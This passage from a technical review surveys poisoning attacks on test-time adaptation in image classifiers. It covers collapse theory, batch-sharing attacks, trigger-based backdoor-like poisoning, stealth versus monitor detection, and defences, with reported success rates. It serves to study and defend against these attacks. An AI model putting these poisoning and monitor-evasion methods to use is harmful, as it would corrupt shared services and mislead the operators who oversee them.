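The timing of the copies matters as much as their number. If the same five copies arrive one at a time, with a clean image of each class after every copy, θ keeps growing and nothing goes wrong. With a running average, by contrast, five poisoned images after warm-up have nearly the same effect whether they arrive together or a few images apart, and clean data always reduce that effect over time.

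With more than two classes, the entropy step raises the score of every class whose probability exceeds e⁻ᴴ, where H is the entropy of the prediction. If a model gives 50% to one class, 30% to another and 2.5% to each of eight more, the threshold is about 24%, so the scores of the top two classes both rise. Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that the gradient vanishes when all classes are equally likely and when the model is completely sure. A trained model is unlikely to start with all classes equally likely, and the entropy step would move it away from that state anyway. The updates therefore move the model toward complete certainty, and the entropy is just as low if the model is certain of the same class for every image.

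Their experiments show that this can happen without an attacker. They tested several methods on 15 successive corruptions of ImageNet. One was pseudo-labelling, a close relative of Tent that trains a model on its own predicted labels. Its error was 45.7% on the ninth corruption, 93.8% on the tenth and 98.5% on the eleventh, where the unadapted model's error was only 26.4%. The sudden failure after a long quiet period looks like bursting, but a collapsed classifier generates none of the fresh information that ends a burst in a controller, and pseudo-labelling's error stayed above 98% to the end of the run.

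Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, give the most detailed theory of collapse. Their model has two classes, each a bell curve on a line, and updates each curve with a running average of the samples it has assigned to that class. To imitate a difficult stream, they relabel some samples of class 1 as class 0. Let d be the distance from the estimated centre of class 0 to the true centre of class 1, and ε the fraction of samples labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. Their theorem is

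d(t) − d(t−1) ≤ α·p₀·(|μ₀ − μ₁| − d(t−1)/(1 − ε(t)))

where α is the weight of the running average, p₀ is the frequency of class 0, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the true centres.

If the centres are 2 apart and ε stays at 0.1, the right-hand side is negative only until d has fallen from 2 to 1.8. A constant error rate therefore guarantees a limited shift, much as a constant false reading does in least squares. Collapse requires ε to keep rising as the centre moves. The theorem assumes this rise rather than deriving it, though it is plausible because a centre that has moved towards class 1 captures more class 1 samples. The simulation does show it. With 6,000 samples, α = 0.05 and 10% of the correct class 1 labels flipped at every step, the two curves merged, whereas without the flips they stayed close to the true distribution.

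Hoang and colleagues then ran real methods through the same corruptions 20 times. RoTTA is meant for changing streams with uneven class frequencies, but its error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 24.6% on the first pass to 70.3% on the last, compared with 43.5% without adaptation. On ImageNet-C, its error fell from 68.3% to 61.8% over the first three passes and then climbed to 99.6%, so early improvement did not mean the method was stable. Similar classes merged first, and the collapsed CIFAR model classified almost every animal as a deer and vehicles as airplanes.

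They state that a collapsed model can't recover without a reset. The two-parameter example above is consistent with this claim for a balanced stream, but neither the example nor their theorem proves it for deep networks.

### Other places where the comparison fails

- More informative data don't necessarily protect a model that lacks a measured answer. Persistent excitation helps least squares because every regressor comes with a measurement. For Tent, a more varied stream only means that the model trains on a wider range of its own guesses. The comparison should improve in systems that do get answers, such as those in the survey by Niu and colleagues that learn from tools, environments or users.
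- In a linear controller the regressors are known signals. In a network, adapting an early layer changes the features that later layers receive, so the same image can have a different effect tomorrow. The offset formulas hold only for small movements.
- Tent adjusts far more parameters than a short stream can identify. ResNet-50 has about 53,000 scales and shifts, and each image contributes one gradient direction. Even a full pass through ImageNet's 50,000 validation images couldn't excite every direction. DUA avoids this problem because each image directly measures the mean of every feature.
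- Recomputed batch statistics have no memory, so drift can't occur, but a single image can do a lot at once. In a batch of 200 with a feature variance of 1, one value ten standard deviations from the mean raises the variance to about 1.5, which shrinks that feature by 18% for every image in the batch.
- A classifier usually doesn't act on the thing it observes, so a misclassified image doesn't change the next image. Instabilities like those in Rohrs's control loops therefore have no counterpart unless users react to the errors.

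### Testable predictions

The calculations lead to the following predictions, several of which existing poisoning experiments can already test.

1. Ten poisoned images should shift DUA's statistics about eleven times as far on a fresh model as after a long warm-up. Similar damage in both cases would count against the forgetting-estimator model.
2. Once DUA has warmed up, half of the shift should disappear after about 138 honest images, whatever the size of the attack.
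3. With a constant share of poisoned images, the long-run damage to a running average should depend on that share and on how extreme the images are. The averaging weight should affect only the speed.
4. For gradient methods, the number of poisoned images needed should grow in proportion to B/η. If it barely changes when B grows and η stays fixed, poisoned images are probably acting through the batch statistics.
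5. If a method only recomputes batch statistics, accuracy should return to normal in the first batch without poisoned images.
6. Entropy minimisation should have a tipping point. Below it, honest images should repair the model after the attack stops, and above it, accuracy should keep falling.
7. Near that tipping point, a burst of poisoned images should do more damage than the same number spread through the stream.
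8. A sequence planned as a whole should need fewer images than one in which the attacker optimises each image separately.
9. Classes with similar features should merge first, so an attack that confuses two similar classes should need fewer images than one that confuses two dissimilar classes.
10. With Adam, the same poisoned batch should do more damage after thousands of batches of confident predictions than after a period of uncertain ones. With plain gradient descent, the optimiser should add no such effect.

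## Experiments in which the attacker shares a batch with the victim

The best-known poisoning experiments on vision models put the hostile images and the victim's image in the same batch. Recomputed batch statistics make each prediction depend on every image in the batch, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the model's parameters to drift. These experiments give precise counts of the poisoned images an attack needs. But most of the control theory concerns errors that build up over time, so the counts test only part of it.

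### The Distribution Invading Attack

Tong Wu and colleagues were the first to demonstrate such an attack, in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. In their Distribution Invading Attack, the attacker picks one image in a batch of 200 and a wrong label for it, then crafts several other images in the batch so that the adapted model assigns that label. The victim's image stays unchanged. The attacker knows the model's current parameters and can read every other image in the batch, as a malicious insider might. The poisoned images can have any valid pixel values, so they needn't look like photographs.

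Wu and colleagues ran 750 trials on each CIFAR benchmark and 375 on ImageNet-C, all at medium severity. They chose the victim and the wrong label at random in each trial. They attacked six adaptation methods: recomputed batch statistics alone, Tent, and four kinds of pseudo-labelling. The table gives the range of success rates across the six.

| Poisoned images out of 200 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
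|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | – | 57.9–80.8% |
| 10 | 23.2–25.9% | 26.1–46.8% | 92.8–99.5% |
| 20 | 45.7–55.5% | 71.6–93.7% | 100% |
| 40 | 82.9–92.8% | 99.9–100% | – |

Without an attack, the model gets about 11% of CIFAR-10-C images wrong, so it would give any particular wrong label only about 1% of the time. Even on this dataset, ten poisoned images help the attacker a great deal.

Ten poisoned images nearly always succeeded on ImageNet-C but succeeded in only about a quarter of trials on CIFAR-10-C. This is probably partly because the ImageNet images in these tests have 49 times as many pixels as the CIFAR images, which gives the attacker more to adjust in each one, and partly because the model is much less reliable on ImageNet-C, where its error rate without an attack was 48%. Reliability seems to matter within ImageNet-C too. Brightening is usually the easiest of the 15 corruptions for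 models to handle, and five poisoned images succeeded in 48% of trials on brightened images, compared with every trial on out-of-focus ones.

The attacker can also raise the error on all the other images instead of changing one prediction. With recomputed statistics, 40 poisoned images raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 10.7% to 28.0%, and 20 raised it on ImageNet-C from 47.8% to 79.0%. Raising the general error takes more images than changing one prediction. On ImageNet-C, five images changed a chosen prediction in most trials but raised the general error by only about nine points.

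### Attackers who know less

Reading other users' images is a strong assumption, so Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who couldn't see them. This attacker used pictures from the training set, with similar noise added, as stand-ins for the rest of the batch. On ImageNet-C pictures with Gaussian noise, the attack's success rate with five poisoned images fell from 92% to 64% for recomputed statistics and to 52% for Tent. With ten poisoned images, it stayed at 100% for recomputed statistics and fell only to 92% for Tent. Each figure comes from only 25 trials, and the attacker still had the victim's image and the model's parameters.

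In a further test, the attacker didn't know which batch would contain the victim, and so had to spread identical poisoned images through the whole stream. Success hardly changed if the victim's batch still contained ten of them on average, but the attacker needed many more images in total. To get an average of ten into each batch of 200, the attacker had to supply 5% of the stream, or about 250 of the 5,000 images in this test.

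*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) relaxed the assumption that the attacker knows the model's current parameters. The attacker controlled 40 images in a batch of 200 and attacked Tent on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. The attack succeeded 72% of the time with the current parameters and 54% with only the original ones from the published model.

Su and colleagues found the Distribution Invading Attack much weaker when they removed several of the attacker's advantages at once. They re-ran it to raise the general error, without access to the model's current parameters or other users' images, and limited how much the attacker could change each picture. Average error across seven adaptation methods rose only from 18.3% to 20.1% on CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-100-C it rose from 37.8% to 43.7%, almost entirely because of Tent and one pseudo-labelling method. On ImageNet-C, with four methods,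 it rose from 60.3% to 62.8%.

They also object that the attacker in the original experiments could tailor the poison to the same images on which the experimenters measured the damage. This is a fair criticism of the figures for general error, but it applies less to the targeted attack, in which the attacker may well know the victim's image, such as a particular person's photograph or a particular road sign. Because the re-run changed several conditions together, it doesn't show which mattered most.

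An attacker may also want predictions for the other images in the batch to stay correct, so that nobody notices the attack. Wu and colleagues added a penalty for errors on those images and tested it on CIFAR-10-C with 40 poisoned images. With the penalty, accuracy on the other images fell by only about two points, and the attack succeeded in more than 75% of trials, compared with 93% without it.

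### Immediate coupling or lasting change?

Poisoned images could affect the victim through the batch's shared mean and variance or through the gradient step that Tent and pseudo-labelling take. Control theory is much more relevant to the gradient step, because only that step makes a lasting change to the parameters.

The Distribution Invading Attack works through the mean and variance of the batch. Wu and colleagues ignored the gradient step when they calculated the poisoned images. Including it made the calculation about ten times slower and usually changed the attack's success rate by less than one percentage point. The attack was also most successful against a method that only recomputes the mean and variance and doesn't learn anything.

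The attack was less effective when the model learned more from each batch. With ten poisoned images on ImageNet-C, raising the learning rate fivefold reduced success from 98.7% to 87.7% against Tent, and from 92.8% to 71.5% against the most resistant kind of pseudo-labelling. Taking five gradient steps per batch instead of one also reduced it. The attacker had assumed that the model wouldn't change, and this assumption became less accurate as the updates grew. An attacker who accounted for the gradient step might do better as the learning rate rises, so these results don't show that faster learning is a good defence.

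Ten extreme values in a batch of 200 have a much larger effect than the single one in the earlier calculation. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the honest images, and ten poisoned images each have a value of 10. The batch mean becomes 0.5 and the standard deviation about 2.4. If the victim's image has a value of 1, normalisation changes it to (1 − 0.5)/2.4, or about 0.2. The later layers then receive about a fifth of the signal they otherwise would, and similar changes happen in many features and layers at once.

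### What this means for the predicted counts

In this example, one poisoned image in a batch of 20 has the same effect as ten in a batch of 200. Wu and colleagues derived the general rule that, in a single layer, each image in a batch of n has an influence proportional to 1/n. They then kept the poisoned share at 10% and varied the batch size. The figures below are for recomputed statistics.

| Batch size | Poisoned images | Success, CIFAR-10-C | Success, CIFAR-100-C | Success, ImageNet-C |
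|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 60.8% | 75.3% | 100% |
| 40 | 4 | 56.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
| 200 | 20 | 55.5% | 93.7% | 100% |

On ImageNet-C, one poisoned image in a batch of ten was enough for the attack to succeed. Park and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10-C. When about 20% of the batch was poisoned, the success rate stayed between 84% and 88% for every batch size from 16 to 200. They also tested a model that labels each pixel of a street scene, and in batches of three, one poisoned image changed the label of a chosen pixel in another image in 69% of trials.

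For this kind of attack, the number of poisoned images is therefore useful only as a share of the batch. Park and colleagues also proved that a single value can move a mean as far as the attacker likes if that value can be any size. However, the range of valid pixels limits the features that an image can produce. The experimental results fit a limited influence per image much better than an unlimited one.

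The forgetting-factor formula for controllers doesn't apply here, because recomputed statistics keep no history. The closest case among the simulated controllers is Yu and colleagues' attack, in which the false readings left the controller's memory after six steps.

Batch size alone can't show whether the poison acts through gradients or batch statistics, because the count grew in proportion to the batch size here even for a method that takes no gradient steps. This undermines the earlier proposal to treat such growth as a sign of poisoned gradients. Varying the learning rate is a better test. A lower learning rate should make the attacker send more images if the poison acts through gradients, but it should hardly matter if the poison acts through batch statistics, apart from the interference described above.

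One idea that does carry over from the controllers is that the number of false inputs an inconspicuous attack needs should depend more on the estimator's gain than on the size of each falsehood. The gain here is 1/n, and the number of poisoned images needed follows it closely. To test the effect of size, Wu and colleagues limited the change in each pixel to 8 levels out of 255, which makes a poisoned image almost indistinguishable from the original. Cutting the permitted change about thirtyfold in this way only doubled the number of images the attack on ImageNet-C needed for near-certain success, from about 16 to about 32.

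This agrees with the prediction, but for a different reason. In a linear estimator, halving each falsehood halves its effect, but a deep network can greatly amplify a small, carefully chosen change. A limit on pixel values therefore only loosely limits how far the features move.

### Measuring what lasts

An experimenter can separate immediate from lasting damage by comparing runs with one poisoned batch to runs with poison in every batch. Park and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, with 40 poisoned images per poisoned batch of 200. In the one-batch runs, the model had adapted only to clean batches before the attack.

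| Adaptation method | Targeted success: one batch / every batch | Error on honest images: one batch / every batch |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed statistics | 83.9% / 84.0% | 31.0% / 35.3% |
| Tent | 72.4% / 74.2% | 28.1% / 35.7% |
| SAR, a variant of Tent meant to be more stable | 77.4% / 76.8% | 27.6% / 31.3% |
| Running average of batch statistics | 18.2% / 16.1% | 21.7% / 28.8% |

Poisoning the earlier batches gave the targeted attack almost no advantage. Each batch had a new victim and a new wrong label, so there was no reason to expect the earlier poison to push the model in a direction that helped later.

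The general error did rise, which Park and colleagues attribute to accumulating damage. But it also rose by 4.3 points with recomputed statistics, which carry nothing from one batch to the next, so that rise must come from some other difference between the runs. If this difference affected the other methods equally, lasting damage accounts for about three points with Tent, about three with the running average and none with SAR. By comparison, the poison immediately added 16 points to the 14.9% error that recomputed statistics had without an attack. This rough estimate suggests that most of the damage in these experiments lasted for only one batch.

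The running average gave each new batch a weight of 0.2, so a poisoned batch moved the statistics about a fifth as far as it would have with full recomputation. This probably explains why the targeted attack so rarely succeeded against the running average. An attacker who keeps poisoning batches in the same direction can eventually produce the full shift, as in the calculation for DUA.

One experiment by Wu and colleagues does show damage through learning. They attacked test-time training in a network that normalises each image separately, so the poisoned images had no shared statistics to alter. They inserted ordinary pictures turned upside down, which gave the network wrong answers to learn from in the rotation task.

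Including 10, 20 and 40 of these poisoned pictures among 200 raised the error on the remaining CIFAR-10-C images from about 14.5% to 18.8%, 21.0% and 25.4%, respectively. Although the pictures were not optimised, 40 of them did more than half as much damage as 40 carefully crafted images did through batch statistics. Removing shared statistics therefore blocks only one of the two routes of attack.

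### Attacking only images with a trigger

The targeted attack by Wu and colleagues requires the attacker to know the victim's image in advance. Nguyen and Nguyen removed this requirement. Their attacker chooses a trigger, such as small patches in the corners or faint stripes, and tries to make the model give the same wrong label to every image with that trigger, without changing its predictions for other images. The trigger gets into the victim's image outside the vision service, for example as a sticker on an object that someone else photographs.

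This attack resembles a backdoor, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training so that a trigger controls its output. Here the attacker never touches the training, and the trigger has almost no effect unless the attacker also places specially altered images in the same batch. Without those images, CIFAR-10-C images with the trigger got the chosen label only about 3% of the time.

The attacker is grey-box and knows neither the adaptation method nor anyone else's images. The attacker therefore crafts the altered images using pictures already in hand, with some standing in for victims and others for bystanders. The attack objective rewards the chosen label on the victim stand-ins, and the stealth objective penalises any change in the predictions for the bystander stand-ins.

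The attacker supplied half of each batch of 200 and could change each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255. Nguyen and Nguyen put the trigger on 5% of images and tested five adaptation methods, all of which adjust the scales and shifts of batch normalisation.

| Benchmark | Success with stripes | Success with patches |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 89.6–95.9% | 79.3–93.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 66.9–81.5% | 88.0–93.5% |
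| ImageNet-C | 95.2–97.0% | 88.5–92.5% |

A third trigger, a slight warping that people can't easily see, succeeded in 81% to 99.7% of cases.

Like Wu and colleagues, Nguyen and Nguyen calculated the attack without simulating a gradient step, and they attribute its success to the shared mean and variance. They didn't test the attack with recomputed statistics alone, which would have shown directly whether learning contributed anything.

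Success fell as the attacker's share of the batch fell. When the share varied evenly between 10% and 50% from batch to batch, average success was about 60%. When it was usually close to 10%, average success was about 38%. Nguyen and Nguyen acknowledge that the attack becomes weak at very small shares. Wu and colleagues' attack succeeded every time on ImageNet-C with a 10% share, but their attacker knew the current parameters and aimed at one known picture. Controlling unknown pictures with less information seems to require a much larger share.

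They also tested the attack against several defences on CIFAR-10-C:

- Discarding images with uncertain predictions didn't help, because the model was even more confident about the attacker's images than about honest ones.
- Replacing the batch mean with the median left success at 72% to 84%.
- A tool that tries to remove triggers from images reduced success with patches from 79–93% to 51–66%.
- CoTTA, an adaptation method that uses a slowly changing average of the model's weights, reduced success to about 13%. It rose again to about 41% when the attacker added blurring, cropping and flipping to the poisoned images.

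The CoTTA result is hard to explain if the attack acts only through batch statistics, because averaging the weights doesn't stop poisoned images from changing the mean and variance. CoTTA can also average its predictions over altered copies of each image, which may provide some of the protection. Without separate tests of the two features, the reason for the drop remains unclear.

### The conflict between success and stealth

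Nguyen and Nguyen measured stealth in two ways that don't need true labels. The first is the distance between the distributions of the model's prediction entropies with and without the attack. The second is how much the attack changes the rate at which the model gives different labels to an image and an altered copy of it. Both measures cover only images that the attacker isn't targeting.

The gradients of the attack and stealth objectives pointed in opposing directions in 99.9% of the steps in which the attacker improved the poisoned images. How the attacker resolved this conflict made a large difference to the result, as these averages for the stripe trigger on CIFAR-10-C show.

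| Attacker's priorities | Success | Entropy distance | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 87.4% | 0.245 | 20.1 |
| Attack and stealth added together | 37.7% | 0.078 | 5.8 |
| A standard method for balancing two objectives | 48.7% | 0.165 | 11.0 |
| Attack first, stealth second | 91.0% | 0.225 | 20.2 |

The last row shows the method Nguyen and Nguyen propose, which is hardly stealthier on these two measures than an attack that ignores stealth. The change in disagreement appears to be in percentage points, and an operator who knows the normal rate should easily notice a change of 20 points. The attack that did stay close to normal behaviour succeeded only 38% of the time.

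The stronger evidence for stealth comes from how often the model predicts each label. On CIFAR-10-C, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacked and normal label frequencies was 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for an earlier attack. With ten classes, chance produces a divergence of about 0.02 in 200 predictions, so a monitor that checks one batch would miss the attack. Over 5,000 predictions, chance produces only about 0.001, so a monitor that pooled them could detect the attack if the mix of images stayed the same and the operator knew the normal frequencies precisely.

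This looks like the trade-off that Bai and colleagues proved for controllers, in which a stealthier attacker can do less damage. The evidence here is weaker because opposed gradients describe one search for poisoned images with one definition of stealth, while their theorem covers every detector and every attack in its setting. The conflict is also partly built into the objectives. The stealth objective measures how far the bystanders' predictions have moved, so it is best when the attacker's images have no effect on the batch, and almost any change that gives those images more influence will make it worse.

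Opposed gradients also don't rule out a better attack that scores well on both objectives. Khazraei and Pajic showed that an attacker who replaces every sensor reading a controller receives can cause large damage with near-perfect stealth. An attacker on a shared vision service is in a weaker position, because benign images keep arriving and the operator can monitor how the model performs on them. Some trade-off is therefore likely, but no one has yet proved how large it must be.

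The need to share a batch with the victim is the main practical limit on both attacks. If a service adapts to each image separately, or never mixes different users' images in a batch, an attacker can't affect the victim through batch statistics. If a service mixes them, the attacker who uses a trigger has to send as many images as all other users combined to reach the success rates of around 90%, and has to keep sending them until an image with the trigger arrives.

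## Experiments in which poisoned inputs change later predictions

If poisoned images change a model's stored parameters, every later user gets predictions from the changed model, even if users' images are kept in separate batches. False readings can likewise change a self-tuning controller's parameters and affect its later actions, so experiments on lasting damage are the fairest test of the comparison between the two systems.

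### Ten noisy images

Cong and colleagues sent poisoned images to models running DUA, TTT, Tent or robust pseudo-labelling (RPL), a relative of Tent whose training signal is less sensitive to wrong predictions. They periodically measured accuracy on 1,000 unpoisoned images. In the Tent and RPL tests, the model recomputed its batch statistics from those images alone, so any remaining damage had to be in the scales and shifts it had learned.

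Their best-known result is that ten poisoned images cut a model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. Their introduction mistakenly attributes this to a TTT model. Their detailed results list the figure among the tests of DUA, and the starting accuracy matches that of the ordinary ResNet-50 they used for DUA, which was trained on CIFAR-100 and classified 76.2% of clean images correctly. The TTT version, which has an extra branch for the rotation task, classified only 65.2% correctly.

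The correction matters because the attack on DUA was the crudest of the four. Cong and colleagues only added random noise to ordinary pictures, whereas they crafted each image on their stand-in model to attack the other methods. Ten noisy pictures were enough because the model had not yet started adapting, and under DUA's schedule the first ten images determine about 55% of the stored means and variances.

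Random noise is also one of the corruptions DUA is meant to handle. The model adapted to noisy pictures, as intended, and the experimenters then tested it on clean ones. A camera that produced ten grainy frames could probably cause a similar drop in accuracy without an attacker.

### Order and recovery

Cong and colleagues also varied the order in which poisoned and honest images arrived. The table shows four of their results for DUA on CIFAR-10-C images with severe glass blur, along with the poisoned images' share of the running mean under DUA's weights.

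| Order of arrival | Poisoned share of the running mean (calculated) | Accuracy (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 poisoned, then 500 honest | 6% | 66.6% |
| 500 poisoned, then 500 honest | 8% | 66.2% |
| 20 poisoned, then 100 honest | 27% | 64.5% |
| 500 honest, then 500 poisoned | 92% | 44.4% |

Accuracy falls as the calculated share rises. Ranking the rows by the number of poisoned images alone would give the wrong order, since 20 poisoned images did more lasting harm than 500 when fewer honest images followed. Four results can't establish a curve, but they are what one would expect from an estimator that forgets. The recovered models were also more accurate than a model without adaptation, which scored 58.1%.

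TTT uses a fixed learning rate, so its updates don't shrink as the model processes more images. On a fresh model, 100 poisoned images lowered accuracy on glass-blurred pictures by 36.9 points. After 5,000 unpoisoned images, 100 poisoned ones lowered it by 22.6 points and 200 lowered it by 32.8. The unpoisoned images gave some protection, but far less than they would have given an estimator that weights all data equally. In a plain average, 200 readings added to 5,000 would make up less than 4% of the total weight.

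Honest images repaired most of the damage with all four methods, and Cong and colleagues concluded that recovery from their attacks is inevitable. This counts against the prediction that entropy minimisation has a tipping point beyond which honest images make things worse. The prediction may still hold for other kinds of poison. To attack Tent, Cong and colleagues crafted images to make the stand-in model as uncertain as possible without favouring any class, whereas the poison in the earlier two-parameter example pushed the model towards one class.

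### Wrong answers to the rotation task

TTT's rotation task helps classification only to the extent that the two tasks' gradients agree. Perry (2020), in *Lethean Attack*, looked for images that would make the gradients oppose each other, and found that ordinary training pictures had this effect if they were already rotated when they arrived, like the upside-down ones Wu and colleagues later used. TTT treats each incoming picture as upright, so it trains the network on the wrong angle.

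The network in this experiment started with 90.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A few dozen rotated pictures lowered its accuracy sharply, and after 1,000 it had fallen to about 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. Images made of random pixels had no effect. Standard adversarial examples and pictures with heavy noise also lowered accuracy, but less and more slowly.

Noisy pictures did great harm to DUA and little to TTT because DUA copies the appearance of whatever it receives, while TTT learns only from its errors about the angle. An attacker therefore has to falsify the angle to harm TTT. Perry's pictures resemble the disturbance in Tsakalis's proof, which made one machine look exactly like another. An honest user whose camera hangs sideways would send similar pictures.

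Changing the pixels instead of the angle also works. Cong and colleagues altered pictures so that a stand-in model misjudged all four rotations. Fifty of these pictures cut a TTT model's accuracy on glass-blurred images from about 64% to 30.9%, and 100 cut it to 27.0%. The poisoned images were far from stealthy. Their rotation loss was about 1.5, slightly worse than the 1.39 from assigning equal probability to the four angles, while the loss on clean images was close to zero. But unpoisoned images with heavy corruption also had a raised loss, so an alarm based on this loss would sometimes go off without an attack.

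Degrading Tent took far more poisoned images than degrading TTT. After 40 poisoned batches of 200 images (8,000 in total), accuracy on foggy CIFAR-10-C pictures had fallen by 12.5 points for Tent and 7.7 for RPL. Tent is probably harder to poison partly because it averages the gradient over 200 images, so each one has a small influence. Another reason, according to Cong and colleagues, is that TTT updates its whole feature extractor while Tent changes only the batch-normalisation layers. Their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

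### Poison mixed with honest traffic

Perry's attacker supplied every image that the model learned from, and in many of Cong and colleagues' tests the poison also arrived in an unbroken run. Su and colleagues consider this unrealistic and classify Cong's attack as one that finishes before adaptation begins. That is a little unfair, since Cong and colleagues also tested mixed streams. In one, 20% poison lowered Tent's accuracy by 2.9 points on clean images and by 11.6 points on low-contrast ones.

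Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, argue that the threat disappears if the attacker can poison only some of the batches or the operator often resets the model. They also object that the Distribution Invading Attack needs the true labels of other users' images to raise the general error, and it lost most of its effect without them. Their replacement requires no labels because it pushes the internal features of unpoisoned images away from the average for the class that the model predicts. In some cases it raised the error on CIFAR-10-C by over four points more than the version with labels did. But their attacker knows the current parameters and targets images in the same batch, so the result doesn't show whether intermittent poisoning can cause lasting damage.

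Su and colleagues placed poisoned batches between honest ones and counted errors only on the honest images. Their attacker is grey-box and starts with the published model. Although the protocol was designed for realism, its default settings were generous to the attacker. Poison made up 50% of the stream, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, or about 77 levels out of 255. Wu and colleagues' nearly invisible poison stayed within 8 levels.

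The attack has three parts:

- **A copy that keeps up.** After each poisoned batch, the attacker trains a copy of the published model to match the probabilities that the service returned.
- **A harmful lesson.** One kind of poison makes the model uncertain among all the wrong classes, which produces large updates. The other makes it confident in a wrong class, with a different wrong class for each true one so that no class becomes suspiciously common.
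- **Ordinary features.** A penalty keeps the internal features of each poisoned image statistically close to those of the original picture.

The copy served the attacker about as well as the real parameters. Poison of the uncertain kind raised Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C to 37.3% when the attacker relied on the published model alone, to 73.9% with the copy, and to 73.6% with the current parameters. Su and colleagues' results suggest that hiding the parameters gives little protection if the service returns full class probabilities, since the attacker can use those to track changes in the parameters. This is at odds with their argument that white-box results exaggerate the danger.

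The penalty on unusual features made the attack both stronger and less conspicuous. With poison of the confident kind, Tent's error was 20.2% without the penalty, hardly above normal, and 54.1% with it. In the trigger attack by Nguyen and Nguyen, stealthier attacks had been less successful. A lasting attack seems to work differently, because the model has to apply what it learned from the poison to clean images, which it does more readily when the two have similar features inside the network. Several of the best attacks on controllers also used data that could have come from a real machine.

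The next table gives the error on CIFAR-10-C under the most damaging attack on each method. Without adaptation, the error was about 44%.

| Method | No attack | Poison spread evenly | Poison concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% | 74.9% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 72.4% | 73.7% |
| EATA, which skips uncertain images | 18.0% | 45.2% | 51.0% |
| TTAC, which matches features to the training data | 17.4% | 34.0% | 34.3% |
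| SAR, a more stable variant of Tent | 18.9% | 26.8% | 27.5% |
| ROID, which keeps blending in the original weights | 16.4% | 19.1% | 20.1% |
| CoTTA, which averages its weights slowly | 16.5% | 18.3% | 20.9% |

Intermittent poison in half the stream thus severely harmed Tent and RPL, but it hardly affected CoTTA and ROID, which remained far better than a model that doesn't adapt. Even in 10% of the stream, poison of the uncertain kind raised Tent's error from 20.7% to 39.2%, so the claim that intermittent attacks are harmless is wrong at least for Tent.

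Tent's error grew more than proportionally with the poisoned share. The confident kind of poison added 1.7 points at a 10% share, 7.2 at 20% and 34.4 at 50%. A linear estimator wouldn't behave like this, but a model that trains on its own wrong predictions might, because each one makes the next more likely. This is some evidence for the mechanism behind the predicted tipping point, but it doesn't show that the damage would have continued after the poison stopped.

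Concentrated poison generally did more harm than the same amount spread evenly. Su and colleagues compared five attacks on three benchmarks, averaging over the adaptation methods. Concentration increased the damage, measured against the error without an attack, in 13 of the 15 comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Both exceptions were on CIFAR-100-C. The effect was small compared with the differences between methods.

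### Are only simple methods vulnerable?

Cong and colleagues think nobody should deploy these methods without a rigorous security assessment. Su and colleagues think the methods are more robust than earlier work suggested, especially those like CoTTA and ROID that average the model's weights. Their results fit this view well on CIFAR-10-C but less well on their other benchmarks. SAR's error rose from 31.6% to 56.1% on CIFAR-100-C and from 61.3% to 72.6% on ImageNet-C, although its designers meant it to be stable.

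Even CoTTA was vulnerable to concentrated doses of ordinary adversarial examples, which raised its error on ImageNet-C from 62.5% to 72.4%. Tent's error rose only from 61.8% to 62.1%. Which method is safer therefore depends on the attack.

The same reversal appears in an attack that doesn't alter any images. *R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024), by the team behind the theory of collapse described earlier, assumes that the attacker has a labelled collection of difficult pictures and sees only the class that the model predicts. The attacker submits pictures from one victim class, keeps those that the model gets wrong and submits them again. The false data are the model's own wrong predictions, which it learns from as if they were correct.

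Many recent methods also train on randomly altered copies of each image, which normally makes adaptation more effective. Under this attack, the copies spread the mistake to nearby images, and the model gradually assigns the victim class's images to the neighbouring class. In the team's simulation with two bell curves, the model collapsed only when the attacker reused wrong predictions and the model also trained on altered copies. Without the copies, the boundary between the classes shifted, but the model still distinguished the two.

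Hoang and colleagues then attacked seven methods for 500 rounds of 64 images each. They measured the error on every class, averaged over the whole attack and over ten choices of victim class.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C: no attack / attack | CIFAR-100-C: no attack / attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 72.9% / 72.9% | 39.4% / 39.4% |
| CoTTA | 31.1% / 34.2% | 42.6% / 43.8% |
| EATA | 29.5% / 34.9% | 29.3% / 42.5% |
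| RMT | 28.7% / 35.0% | 33.7% / 41.6% |
| ROID | 28.4% / 37.2% | 28.9% / 47.3% |
| TRIBE | 45.4% / 55.0% | 36.1% / 56.9% |
| PeTTA | 33.9% / 47.0% | 36.3% / 46.2% |
| RoTTA | 44.9% / 58.7% | 37.5% / 53.5% |

CoTTA again did well, but ROID, which had resisted nearly every attack in the tests by Su and colleagues, lost 18 points on CIFAR-100-C. PeTTA lost 13 on CIFAR-10-C, although the same team had designed it to prevent collapse. Plain entropy minimisation, the core of Tent, was more robust than methods that train on altered copies. On CIFAR-100-C, every attacked model was less accurate than one that doesn't adapt. The effect on ImageNet-C was much smaller, at most about seven points.

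These results show that more complex methods are vulnerable too. They don't show that the attack is practical, because it took 32,000 images (500 rounds of 64) with no honest traffic in between, and the attacker has to know the correct labels. On a busy service, other users' images would dilute the effect, and Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack must occupy the stream for a long time.

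*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, November 2025) studies a variant in which damage spreads between devices. The devices use federated learning, in which each trains its own copy of a model and a server combines the copies without seeing anyone's data. The paper describes an attacker who controls one device, but in its main experiment five of ten devices are malicious and poison half of each batch, so a quarter of all the images are poisoned. Iftee and colleagues used the two kinds of poison devised by Su and colleagues and measured accuracy on the honest devices.

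| Method and benchmark | All devices honest | Under attack, models combined | Under attack, models kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|
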